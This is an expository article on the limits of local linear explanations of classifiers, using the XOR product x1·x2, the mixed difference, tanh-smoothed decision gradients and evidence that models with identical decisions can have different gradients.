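# Local linear explanations, XOR-like feature interactions and the gradient of a smoothed decision function

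## What is a local linear explanation, and what is an XOR-like interaction?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and ordinary mail, or molecules into mutagenic and harmless ones. The program receives each input as a list of numbers called features, such as word counts or counts of chemical groups. When a classifier has learned from data, as a neural network does, people usually cannot tell from its internal arithmetic why it put a particular input in a particular class. Many explanation methods approximate the classifier near that input by a linear function (a weighted sum of the features plus a constant) and present the weights as the explanation. A weight of 3 on a feature then means that, near this input, a small rise in the feature raises the output by about three times as much.

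A local linear explanation is a short list with one number per feature. But in some classifiers, the effect of one feature reverses depending on the value of another. The simplest case is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Whether or not the first condition holds, the answer still depends on the second.

### Score, decision and boundary

Two-class classifiers commonly compute a real number, the *score* g(x), where x is the list of all features, and then choose a class by the score's sign. The *decision function* is sign(g(x)), which is +1 or −1. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs where g(x) = 0 and the decision changes.

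Perhaps the simplest classifier with an XOR-like decision has two features and the score g(x1, x2) = x1·x2. The score is positive when the features have the same sign and negative when their signs differ. To see XOR in it, write "false" as +1 and "true" as −1:

| First condition | Second condition | XOR | x1 | x2 | Score x1·x2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
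| false | true | true | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| true | false | true | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| true | true | false | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

If +1 means "true" instead, the product is the complement of XOR, "both or neither", but what follows holds under either choice. Computer scientists more often code false and true as 0 and 1. Liu (2023), in *Reading Perceptrons*, derives the formula for that coding by writing XOR as "x1 and not x2, or x2 and not x1" and "not x" as 1 − x, which gives x1(1 − x2) + (1 − x1)x2 = x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2. Substituting 1 − 2x for each ±1 feature turns the product into 1 − 2(x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2), so the two codings are interchangeable. The ±1 form is easier to work with because it has only the product, while the 0/1 form also has terms for the single features.

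The score is also defined between and beyond the four corners; at (0.5, −2), for example, it is −1. The decision boundary consists of the two coordinate axes, which divide the plane into four quadrants, with opposite decisions in adjacent quadrants.

The decision function is constant inside each quadrant, so small changes to the input don't change its value. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) describes the same difficulty with threshold units, whose derivative is infinite at the threshold and zero everywhere else. A common remedy is to use a *smoothed decision function*, here tanh(βg(x)). The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1, and a larger β makes its step steeper. When the score g(x) is 1, the smoothed output is about 0.76 with β = 1 and about 0.9999 with β = 5. With β = 5, the input is already on the nearly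 flat part of the curve, which is called *saturation*.

### Two ways to get a linear explanation

The *gradient* of an output is the vector of its partial derivatives, one per feature. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes and the others stay fixed. For the product, the derivative is x2 with respect to x1 and x1 with respect to x2, so the gradient at (x1, x2) is (x2, x1).

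A gradient turns directly into a linear function. The *first-order Taylor approximation* of g around an input takes the value of g there and adds, for each feature, the partial derivative times the distance moved. Around (1, 1) the product has the value 1 and the gradient (1, 1), and so

x1·x2 ≈ 1 + (x1 − 1) + (x2 − 1) = x1 + x2 − 1.

The approximation is close at (1.1, 0.9), where it gives 1 and the true score is 0.99, but far off at (−1, −1), where it gives −3 and the true score is 1. It is called local because it is reliable only near the point where it was computed.

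Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, explained a prediction by taking the gradient, at the input of interest, of the probability that the classifier assigns to the positive class. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in that feature raises or lowers the probability, and the absolute value shows by how much. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, likewise describe gradients as local approximations of feature coefficients. They class them as a method of *attribution*, which assigns each feature a number for its share in, or influence on, one prediction.

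A local linear explanation can also be found without differentiation, by running the classifier on many altered copies of the input and fitting a linear function to the outputs. LIME is the best-known method of this kind. Such methods need only the ability to run the classifier, whereas differentiation needs access to its internals, or at least a smooth output. The fitted function is a *surrogate*, a simple model that imitates the classifier near one input, and its *fidelity* is how closely it matches the classifier there.

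These two procedures are closer relatives than they look. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, put both under one definition. Choose a class of simple models, a probability distribution of perturbations around the input, and a loss, meaning a measure of disagreement. The explanation is the simple model with the smallest expected loss:

h* = the h that minimises E[ loss(f, h) at the perturbed input ],

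where f is the classifier's output, h ranges over linear functions, and E is the average over perturbations. If the loss is the squared difference between the outputs of f and h, the definition describes fitting to samples. If it is the squared distance between their gradients, and the perturbations are Gaussian noise whose width shrinks to zero, the definition yields the plain gradient at the point. Han and colleagues fit eight popular methods into this scheme, all with linear h. For the product at (1, 1), symmetric Gaussian noise leads to the weights 1 and 1 by either route.

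The neighbourhood is therefore part of the explanation, and the meaning of the weights is not fully specified without it. Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that however well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the distance, measured over the whole input space, between f and the best simple model. This is a worst-case result, because they prove it by choosing a point where the explanation fits badly and constructing a neighbourhood that contains it. For the product, one such point is (−1, −1), another row of the same truth table, where the approximation from (1, 1) is off by 4.

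### Feature interaction and the mixed difference

Two features *interact* when the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, illustrate this with the function w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x1·x2. The first two terms are *main effects*, which each feature has by itself, and the third is an interaction. Their example from language is "not good", where two words create a negative sentiment together. They trace the idea to nineteenth-century agricultural trials at Rothamsted in England, where John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert tested factors in all their combinations instead of one at a time.

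Formally, two features interact in f when f cannot be written as a function of one plus a function of the other. By this definition, x1 and x2 interact in sin(x1 + x2), even though the expression contains no product.

A calculation with four values of the function detects interactions. Pick two values a and a′ for the first feature and b and b′ for the second. Moving the first feature from a′ to a changes the output by f(a,b) − f(a′,b) if the second feature is at b, and by f(a,b′) − f(a′,b′) if it is at b′. The *mixed difference* is the gap between these two effects:

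f(a,b) − f(a,b′) − f(a′,b) + f(a′,b′).

For XOR in the ±1 coding, raising x1 from −1 to +1 changes the output by +2 when x2 = +1 and by −2 when x2 = −1. With a = b = +1 and a′ = b′ = −1, the mixed difference is 1 − (−1) − (−1) + 1 = 4. For the sum x1 + x2 at the same four corners, it is 2 − 0 − 0 + (−2) = 0. In the 0/1 coding, the mixed difference for XOR is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, so the coding changes its size and sign but not whether it is zero.

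The mixed difference of any sum u(x1) + v(x2) is zero, because each value of u and v appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Conversely, if the mixed difference is zero for all choices of values, fixing a′ and b′ and rearranging gives f(a,b) = f(a,b′) + f(a′,b) − f(a′,b′). The right-hand side is a function of a plus a function of b, so the features do not interact. A linear function is such a sum, so its mixed difference is always zero.

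Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, describe the mixed difference geometrically. The four inputs are the corners of a rectangle, the four outputs are heights above them, and the mixed difference is zero exactly when a flat plane passes through all four heights. The mixed difference divided by the two side lengths of a small rectangle approximates a second derivative, an off-diagonal entry of the *Hessian*, the matrix of all second derivatives. For the product, this quotient is exactly 1 on a rectangle of any size. Li, Jaekel and Dellen (2026), in *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks*, compute the same four-point formula between an input and a reference input, or *baseline*, and average its absolute value over many pairs to compare how strongly different networks couple two features.

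Not every interaction is XOR-like. AND, in the 0/1 coding, has the mixed difference 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Its first input has no effect when the second is 0 and a positive effect when the second is 1, so the effect changes in size but never reverses direction, as it does with XOR. It also matters which output one examines, because a hard threshold can create an interaction that the underlying score lacks. The score x1 + x2 − 1.5 is a sum with no interaction, but its sign computes AND, and the mixed difference of that sign is 1 − (−1) − (−1) + (−1) = 2.

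Interactions that reverse or cancel a feature's effect do occur in practice. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether chemical compounds cause mutations, using counts of 142 molecular substructures, and computed the gradient for each of 4,512 test compounds. The gradient for epoxide, a chemical group known to make molecules mutagenic, was positive in almost all the non-steroids that contained it but slightly negative in almost all the steroids that did. Chemists already knew that steroids are immune to epoxide's effect. The researchers saw this dependence on context by comparing many local explanations, and a single gradient for one steroid or one non-steroid would not have shown it.

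### Why XOR is the standard test case

XOR is well known because the earliest neural networks could not compute it. A one-layer perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold, so with two inputs its decision boundary is a straight line. No straight line separates the two classes of XOR. One class contains (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and the other contains (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). The origin is the midpoint of both pairs, so a separating line would need the origin on both sides.

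Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology turned such observations into a theory. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967) graded yes/no properties by their order. A property's order is the smallest k for which one can decide the property by comparing a weighted sum of partial tests with a threshold, where each test uses at most k inputs. AND and OR have order 1, while XOR and its complement have order 2. Parity, which is whether an odd number of inputs is on, extends XOR to n inputs. It has order n, so at least one partial test must use all the inputs. Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) presented the theory at greater length.

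The XOR limit in Minsky and Papert's book applies to networks without an intermediate layer of units, though people sometimes remember the book as a proof that no neural network can compute XOR. Rumelhart and colleagues point out that Minsky and Papert knew an intermediate layer removes the limit; nobody in 1969 had a dependable rule for training that layer. For XOR, one intermediate unit is enough. It switches on only when both inputs are on, and it feeds into the output with weight −2, while each input feeds in directly with weight +1. The output unit therefore receives x1 + x2 − 2·(x1 AND x2), which is the 0/1 formula again, since the product of two 0/1 numbers is their AND.

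### Which change, or which rule?

Someone who asks for an explanation of a prediction may want to know which small change to the input would alter the output. Baehrens and colleagues address this question with vectors that show the directions in which moving the input affects the prediction most. Or the person may want to know what rule produced the output, and would then expect the explanation to hold for other inputs too. For this second purpose, Han and colleagues propose a minimum standard called "model recovery", under which a method that gives linear explanations should be able to return the classifier exactly if the classifier is itself a linear function. The standard does not cover the product x1·x2, which is not linear.

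The point (1, 1) shows how different the two questions are. There, the product and a second classifier with score x1 + x2 − 1 both have a score of 1 and a gradient of (1, 1), so slightly lowering either feature lowers both scores. Yet the second classifier computes AND if +1 stands for "true", and the two classify (−1, −1) differently. Changing only one feature from (1, 1), by any amount, does not distinguish them either, because both scores equal x1 when x2 is held at 1, and both equal x2 when x1 is held at 1. The scores differ only when both features change.

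## Why can a first-order approximation not represent a product of two features?

With two features, a first-order approximation has the form h(x1, x2) = w0 + w1·x1 + w2·x2. No choice of w0, w1 and w2 makes h equal the product x1·x2 at all four corners (±1, ±1). If they were equal at every corner, they would have the same mixed difference, f(1, 1) − f(1, −1) − f(−1, 1) + f(−1, −1), but this is always 0 for h and 4 for the product.

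The same argument shows how large the error must be. The error x1·x2 − h(x1, x2) has a mixed difference of 4 − 0 = 4. A mixed difference adds two of the four errors and subtracts the other two, so the sizes of the errors sum to at least 4, and some corner has an error of size 1 or more. A *generalised additive model*, which replaces the straight lines with one curve per feature, u(x1) + v(x2), has the same limitation because its mixed difference is also zero. It cannot even have the right sign at every corner, because a function with the signs of XOR has a positive mixed difference.

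In *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem*, Freedman (2019) proves the result in the 0/1 coding by substituting the corners into the formula one at a time. XOR is 0 at (0, 0), so w0 must be 0. It is 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so both weights must be 1. The formula then gives 2 at (1, 1), where XOR is 0.

### The closest linear function

When no exact fit exists, the usual choice is the *least-squares* fit, which has the smallest sum of squared errors. Over the four corners, that sum is

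Σ (w0 + w1·x1 + w2·x2 − x1·x2)² = 4(w0² + w1² + w2² + 1).

The cross terms cancel when the squared error is summed over the four corners. For example, x1 times x1·x2 equals x2 at every corner, and x2 is +1 at two corners and −1 at the other two. The sum is smallest when all three weights are zero, so the best linear fit to XOR is the constant 0. Its squared error of 4 equals the total squared variation of the product around its mean, so the fit explains none of the variance.

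In the 0/1 coding, Freedman gets the constant 0.5 as the best fit, with a total squared error of 1. This fit is wrong at every corner, while the constant 1 is right at two corners but has a total squared error of 2.

A linear fit approximates AND much better than XOR, although AND is not linear either. Freedman's least-squares fit to AND is 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.25, which explains two-thirds of the variance. Thresholding this fit at 0.5 gives AND exactly. For XOR, the fit has the same value for every input, so no threshold can separate the classes.

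### The tangent at one point

A local explanation has an easier task than fitting all four corners, since it only has to be accurate near one input. Around any point (a1, a2), the product splits exactly into four terms:

x1·x2 = a1·a2 + a2(x1 − a1) + a1(x2 − a2) + (x1 − a1)(x2 − a2).

The first three terms form the tangent, with slopes (a2, a1), and the last term is its error. If the features move by u and v, the error is u·v. Because (|u| − |v|)² is never negative, the size of u·v is at most (u² + v²)/2. Within distance r of the point, it is therefore at most r²/2, or 0.005 for r = 0.1. The error reaches this maximum when both features move by the same amount, and it is zero when only one moves.

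At every point, as at (1, 1), the tangent is thus exact until both features change. (This does not carry over to the tanh-smoothed version, which bends along each feature as well.) The table compares the tangent at (1, 1) with the product, and "flip" means reversing a feature's sign:

| Change from (1, 1) | New input | Tangent x1 + x2 − 1 | True score x1·x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
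| flip the first | (−1, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| flip the second | (1, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| flip both | (−1, −1) | −3 | 1 |

When two features are each 1 or −1 and both start at 1, flipping either one alone lowers their product by 2. The tangent at the starting point adds the two drops and predicts −3 when both flip, but the second flip undoes the first and the product returns to 1. The error of 4 equals the product's mixed difference, and any linear function that is correct at three of the four corners must miss the fourth by that amount. The constant 0 spreads the same total error evenly, with an error of 1 at each corner.

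In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. To explain its prediction for a two-year-old boy in second class, they fixed his features one at a time and recorded how the average prediction changed. After they had fixed his sex, fixing his ticket class lowered the predicted chance of survival by 6.6 percentage points, while fixing his age instead raised it by 26.6 points. These effects add up to a rise of 20 points, but fixing both features raised the chance by 74.6 points. The additional 54.6 points are a mixed difference. Second class lowered the prediction by 6.6 points for a male passenger of unspecified age but raised it by 48 points for a two-year-old boy.

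### Isn't every smooth function locally linear?

One can object that none of this matters for a local explanation, because any smooth function looks linear from close enough. LIME rests on this idea. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) describe LIME's premise as being that a classifier becomes simpler, and easier for a linear surrogate to imitate, the closer one looks at an input. They also find that LIME's surrogate can degenerate when the neighbourhood is too small.

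The objection is correct for small changes. For the product, the tangent is a good approximation only over distances much shorter than D, the point's distance from the origin. The length of the gradient equals D, so over a distance r the tangent gives changes of up to r·D, with an error of at most r²/2. At (1, 1) with r = 0.1, the largest change is about 0.14 and the largest error is 0.005. At (0.05, 0.05) with the same r, the largest change is about 0.007, but the error can still be 0.005.

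Some features cannot change by a small amount. A word is either in an email or not, so the smallest possible change is to add or remove it. The objection also assumes that an explanation can use as small a neighbourhood as it likes. Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018) point out in *Can I Trust You More?* that a linear function fitted to infinitesimally close points will be accurate, but may consist of little more than its constant term, which contains no information about the features. To get informative weights, the fit has to include points some distance away, and over that distance the classifier may already be curved. They tested this on a network that rates the sentiment of sentences. For sentences in which they detected interactions, a linear fit had a mean squared error of 0.101 in the neighbourhood. Adding one interaction reduced the error to 0.056, and adding all the detected ones reduced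 it to 0.024.

Even a classifier that is exactly linear around the input can compute XOR. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, which means they divide the input space into regions and are linear in each. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023) uses XOR as its running example for such networks. The piecewise-linear function |x1 − x2| matches XOR in the 0/1 coding. Where x1 is larger than x2, it equals x1 − x2, so the weights 1 and −1 are exact in that half of the square. In the other half, both weights have the opposite sign. At (0, 1), the formula from the first half gives −1, but the true output is 1. The interaction comes entirely from the change in weights at the line x1 = x2, which a linear explanation of a point inside either half does not include.

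### Comparing tangents at several points

At (1, 1), the slope for x1 is 1 because x2 is 1, but the weights (1, 1) don't show this dependence. *Beyond feature attribution* (2026) warns that explanations that give each feature a single number hide the interaction in those numbers, and that users may conclude that the model evaluates each feature independently. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) notes that when two features interact, one can measure the influence of x1 only by fixing x2 or averaging over it. A tangent fixes x2 at its value in the explained input.

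A second tangent can show the dependence. At (1, −1) the slope for x1 is −1. Since x1 has the same value at both points, only x2 can account for the reversal. The two points must share the same x1 because a slope can also vary with its own feature, as in x1² + x2, where the features do not interact. Integrating the gap between the slopes of x1 at x2 = 1 and at x2 = −1 over x1 from −1 to 1 gives the mixed difference. For the product, the gap is always 2 and the interval has length 2, so the mixed difference is 4.

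This caution applies to an example from Baehrens and colleagues, who trained a classifier to separate one species of iris, versicolor, from two others, setosa and virginica. The explanations for setosa and virginica pointed in opposite directions, because setosa has a smaller petal area than versicolor and virginica has a larger one. The reversal shows that the classifier is not linear, but not that petal length and petal width interact. Both measurements differ between setosa and virginica, so a separate curved effect for each could produce the same reversal.

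*Individual conditional expectation* (ICE) plots, introduced in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013), can make the comparison for many inputs at once. They show, for each input in a dataset, how the output changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. A companion plot shows the slopes of these curves. For the product, each input's curve for x1 is a straight line through the origin with slope x2, so inputs with different values of x2 have lines that cross at zero. The older partial dependence plot shows only the average of the curves, which here is flat if x2 averages zero. According to *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), parallel ICE curves indicate additive effects, and diverging or crossing curves indicate interactions. In its clinical data, a higher maximum heart rate went with a lower predicted risk, but the decline was steeper for some patients than for others.

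### Points where the gradient vanishes

At the origin, the gradient of x1·x2 is (0, 0), so the first-order approximation is the constant 0. As an explanation, this suggests that neither feature matters. Changing either feature alone leaves the score at 0, but changing both makes it nonzero, and inputs of both classes lie arbitrarily close to the origin.

Baehrens and colleagues discuss a related case in which three clusters of data lie in a row and the middle cluster belongs to a different class from the outer two. The class probability peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so the gradient there is zero even though horizontal position determines the class. They suggest using the Hessian instead, which identifies the relevant direction unless the probability is completely flat.

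With more than two features, a second-order approximation can fail at the origin too. The product of d features, x1·x2·…·xd, is the ±1 form of parity. Differentiating with respect to one feature removes it from the product, and differentiating twice with respect to the same feature gives zero. Every derivative of order below d is therefore zero at the origin, because any product that remains still contains at least one feature. The only nonzero derivative there is the one taken once with respect to each of the d features, which equals 1. With three features, both the gradient and the Hessian at the origin are zero.

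Away from the origin, the tangent becomes less useful as d grows. At (1, …, 1) every slope is 1. If k features flip to −1, the tangent gives 1 − 2k, while the true product is +1 for even k and −1 for odd k. The tangent therefore has the right sign only when k is zero or odd, which covers 2^(d−1) + 1 of the 2^d corners. That is three of four corners for two features, but 513 of 1,024 for ten, barely better than chance. Higher-order Taylor terms help only gradually. An approximation of order m is exact for up to m flips but is off by 2^(m+1) at m + 1 flips. Only order d is exact everywhere, which fits Minsky and Papert's result for parity.

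The features in a parity function are also hard to detect with statistical tests. *A study of local optima for learning feature interactions using neural networks* (2020) defines a k-feature XOR by the sign of a product and adds irrelevant features to the data. Models that use fewer than k of the relevant features cannot discriminate between the classes, so it is very hard to identify which features are relevant. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, use the same property in a proof about three-feature XOR. When each 0/1 input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, averaging the XOR over any one input gives 1/2, whatever the values of the other two.

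### Changing the features

The impossibility proof assumes that x1 and x2 are the only features. Freedman adds a third input, x3 = x1·x2, and linear regression then recovers the 0/1 formula for XOR as the weighted sum x1 + x2 − 2·x3. In the ±1 coding, the formula is x3. Whether a classifier is linear therefore depends on the features used to describe it.

Other changes of features also remove the interaction. With the sum s = x1 + x2 and the difference t = x1 − x2, the product becomes (s² − t²)/4. This is a function of s plus a function of t, so s and t do not interact, although the function is still curved. If both features are always positive, as petal length and petal width are, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log(x1·x2) = log x1 + log x2. Taking logarithms doesn't work for XOR, where the features or their effects change sign.

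Freedman notes that one generally does not know beforehand which feature to add to a linear model. The 142 molecular substructures in the mutagenicity data of Baehrens and colleagues would give 10,011 pairwise products and 467,180 products of three. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) gives the example of an outcome that depends on education times experience. Without that product as a feature, a logistic regression, whose score is linear, cannot represent it and spreads its weight over education, experience and other features correlated with them.

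Adding products as features also changes what the weights mean. In x1 + x2 − 2·x3, the weight of 1 on x1 is the effect of raising x1 by 1 while x2 and x3 stay fixed. But when x2 is 1, raising x1 from 0 to 1 also raises the product x3 from 0 to 1, so the output falls by 1 instead of rising by 1.

The choice of features also matters when the explanation uses different features from the classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explain image classifiers by the presence or absence of patches of the image. They note that such patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned images as "retro", since the tone belongs to the whole image. They also accept that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear even near the input, and suggest estimating the explanation's fidelity and showing it to the user.

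### XOR in data

The same cancellation occurs when a statistician examines data one feature at a time. In *Explaining the data or explaining a model?*, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020) drew 10,000 examples in which two inputs were independently 0 or 1 with equal probability and the label was their XOR. Whatever the value of one input, the label is 1 with probability 1/2, so it is independent of each input alone, although the two together determine it. Every pairwise measure they tried was 0, including measures designed to detect non-linear dependence.

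They then trained XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many decision trees, and it classified a validation set perfectly. But its built-in importance score was about 1 for one input and about 0 for the other, and either input could get the high score. The score measures how much accuracy improves at the branches where a tree uses a feature. The first split, on either input, leaves both branches evenly mixed, so accuracy doesn't improve. The second split separates the classes completely, so the feature that the tree happens to use second receives the entire score. SHAP, a method that averages a feature's contribution over combinations of the other features, gave both inputs the same value, 3.19. Equal values better reflect the inputs' equal roles, but they don't reveal the interaction, because two inputs whose effects simply add up could also receive equal values.

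The complete independence in this example requires balanced inputs. Suppose that the first input is 1 in 90% of cases and the second in half of them. XOR is then 1 with probability 0.9 when the second input is 0, and with probability 0.1 when it is 1, so the second input alone predicts the label well. The product can still be split into a tangent and an error. If the features are independent and have means m1 and m2, the error term (x1 − m1)(x2 − m2) averages zero and is uncorrelated with both features, so the least-squares linear fit to the product is the tangent at (m1, m2).

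For balanced inputs in the ±1 coding, the mean point is the origin and the fit is the constant 0. In the unbalanced example, the mean point is (−0.8, 0), so the fit has a slope of 0 for the first feature and −0.8 for the second. This fit explains 64% of the variance using only the second feature, even though XOR depends on both features in the same way.

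## What does the gradient of a tanh-smoothed decision reveal?

The previous section approximated the score x1·x2. Someone who sees only the classifier's decision, sign(x1·x2), may want that explained instead. The decision's gradient is zero inside each quadrant and undefined on the boundary, so a gradient-based explanation either assigns zero to both features or does not exist.

The smoothed decision function tanh(βg(x)) has a gradient wherever the score g has one. By the chain rule,

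∇tanh(βg) = β · sech²(βg) · ∇g,

where sech²(u) = 1 − tanh²(u) is a bell-shaped curve with height 1 at u = 0. The gradient of the smoothed decision is therefore the gradient of the score times a positive number, and this number is the same for every feature.

### On the boundary and away from it

On the boundary, the score is 0 and the multiplier is β, so the gradient is β∇g. Unless ∇g is zero, this vector is perpendicular to the boundary, because the score stays at 0 along the boundary. At (0, 1), for example, the boundary is vertical and the gradient is (β, 0), which is horizontal.

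Away from the boundary, sech²(βg) quickly approaches 4·exp(−2β|g|), so the gradient is approximately 4β·exp(−2β|g|)·∇g. With β = 10, the multiplier of ∇g falls tenfold each time the score moves another 0.115 away from zero. This effect is called saturation. In their 2024 review, Wang and colleagues describe how it affects explanations: the gradients of some features are close to 0 even if the model depends heavily on them.

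A larger β makes the gradient larger on the boundary and confines it to a thinner strip. The sum of the gradient along a path changes much less, because it equals the total change in the output, tanh(βg(end)) − tanh(βg(start)). If the path starts in the negative class and ends in the positive one, this total tends to 2 as β grows, the same as the jump in the hard decision. On the straight path from (−1, 1) to (1, 1), the total is 1.52 for β = 1 and within 10⁻⁸ of 2 for β = 10. With β = 10, 76% of the change occurs on the middle tenth of the path, where x1 lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

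### Five inputs to the same classifier

The table shows the gradient of tanh(10·x1·x2) at five points.

| Input (x1, x2) | Score | Smoothed decision | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.76 | (4.2, 0.42) |
| (1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.76 | (0.42, 4.2) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.00 | (8×10⁻⁸, 8×10⁻⁸) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | (10, 0) |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The points (0.1, 1) and (1, 0.1) have the same score and the same decision, but their weights are swapped. At (0.1, 1), the weight of x1 is ten times that of x2, and the decision flips once x1 has fallen by 0.1, whereas x2 would have to fall by 1. For the product, the weights are inversely proportional to these distances at every point off the boundary. Changing x1 alone reaches the boundary after a distance of |x1|, and changing x2 alone after |x2|, while the weights are in the ratio |x2| to |x1|. For other scores, this relation is only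 an estimate, since the score may curve on the way to the boundary.

The larger weight thus belongs to the feature that needs the smaller change to flip the decision. This does not mean that the rule relies more on that feature, since the product is symmetric in the two. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) makes a similar distinction in a regression example. There, plain gradients gave each linear effect a value close to one for all inputs, so they measured how sensitive the output was to a feature rather than how much the feature's value contributed to the prediction.

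At (1, 1), reversing the sign of either feature would flip the decision, yet both weights are practically zero. The weights are equal, which correctly reflects the rule's symmetry, but a user who sees only their size would conclude that neither feature matters.

At (0, 1), x2 has a weight of exactly zero and x1 has a positive weight. At (0, −1), the gradient is (−10, 0), so changing x2 reverses the sign of x1's weight. As with the tangents of the score, one has to compare two points to see this.

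As shown in the previous section, the gradient of the score is zero at the origin. The smoothed gradient is therefore zero there too, even though the origin lies on the boundary, where the multiplier is at its maximum. The boundary has no single perpendicular direction at the origin because the two axes cross there.

### How steep should the curve be?

Every positive β gives the same decisions, so we cannot use the decisions to choose β. Away from the boundary, raising β first increases the gradient and then shrinks it towards zero. At (0.1, 1), the weight of x1 is 0.99 for β = 1, 4.2 for β = 10 and 0.009 for β = 50. For a given score g, the multiplier reaches its maximum of about 0.45/|g| when β is about 0.77/|g|. No single β suits all inputs, because the β that maximizes the multiplier at (0.1, 1) is about 7.7, which gives weights of only about 6×10⁻⁶ at (1, 1).

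Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) encountered this trade-off in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, which rebuilds the Atari 2600 games console as a differentiable program so that researchers can check explanation methods against a fully known mechanism. The console's programs contain hard branches of the form "if this flag is set, jump to that instruction". To compute the gradient, they replaced each branch with a gate σ(αz), where z encodes the flag and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Since σ(2u) = (1 + tanh(u))/2, this gate is a shifted and rescaled tanh, and α corresponds to 2β.

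Maier and colleagues compared three values of α at z = 0.25, where the slope of the gate is 0.47 for α = 2, 0.89 for α = 6 and 0.13 for α = 20. The rule above puts the best value at about 6.2. They use the gate only to compute gradients and keep the hard branch for the program's output. That output matches their reference emulator exactly on all 64 games they tested. They call the results "surrogate gradients", which is an apt name because the gradients describe the gate rather than the branch, which has no useful gradient.

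In ordinary classifiers, the steepness often comes from calibration. *Temperature scaling* divides the raw scores by a positive number T, which developers fit on held-out data to make the predicted probabilities more reliable. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025) notes that this never changes the predicted class. With two classes and the probability σ(g/T), it amounts to setting β = 1/(2T). Recalibrating a classifier can therefore change the length of every gradient without changing any decision.

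### What do classifiers with the same decisions have in common?

The score is as free as the steepness. If c(x) is a positive function, c·g has the same sign as g everywhere, and so it gives the same decisions and the same boundary. Its gradient is

∇(c·g) = c∇g + g∇c.

On the boundary, g is 0 and the second term disappears, so the two scores have gradients in the same direction. Elsewhere, the second term can turn the gradient in any direction. For example, c = exp(a·x1) gives the score x1·x2·exp(a·x1), whose gradient at (1, 1) is exp(a)·(1 + a, 1). With a = 0, the features have equal weights. With a = 9, the weight of x1 is ten times that of x2, with a = −1 it is zero, and with a = −2 it is negative. All four scores classify every input the same way, and at the boundary point (0, 1) they all have the gradient (1, 0). Applying tanh does not remove the differences in direction at (1, 1),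 because tanh changes only the length of a gradient.

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove a general version. For any two-class classifier and any unrelated function that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable, there is a second classifier that assigns the same label to every input but has the gradient of the unrelated function everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin strip along the decision boundary. They construct it by dividing the input space into regions with a constant label and shifting the unrelated function by a constant in each region so that it has the right sign. The shift does not affect the gradient, and the new score has to pass through zero only in the strip.

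Training can produce networks that make nearly identical decisions but have very different gradients. Black and colleagues trained hundreds of networks on each of seven datasets, changing only the random starting weights or leaving out one training example, and compared the gradients of different networks at the same test input. On German Credit, a dataset for predicting credit risk, two networks with different starting weights shared on average just over one of their five most heavily weighted features. But for 57% of the test inputs, at least two of the compared networks also disagreed about the label, so this is weaker evidence that gradients differ when decisions agree. The Seizure dataset gives clearer evidence. Labels differed for only 6% of the test inputs, but the overlap between the top-five lists was 12%, slightly less than the 14% for two random inputs to the same network. On the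 Adult dataset, the overlap was 83%, so training does not always produce such different gradients.

The problem also affects SHAP attributions. Thackshanaramana compared them for pairs of models that made the same predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the two lists of features was below 0.5. Models of the same type, such as two tree-based models, agreed much more than a tree-based and a linear model did.

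### Smoothing a decision tree

A decision tree applies a series of tests such as "x1 > 0", and its positive class is a union of boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, distinguishes two scores that a network might learn from such a tree. One gives the right decisions after thresholding, and the other is close to the tree's own output, which is 1 inside the boxes and 0 outside.

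These tasks differ greatly in difficulty as measured by *Radon total variation*, which Kumar uses. This is roughly the smallest total weight with which an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can represent a function. It is infinite for the tree's hard output. Replacing each question with a logistic curve leaves it infinite if a box involves two or more questions about different features. Blurring the whole output with a Gaussian makes it finite, but Kumar's upper bound grows exponentially with the number of features.

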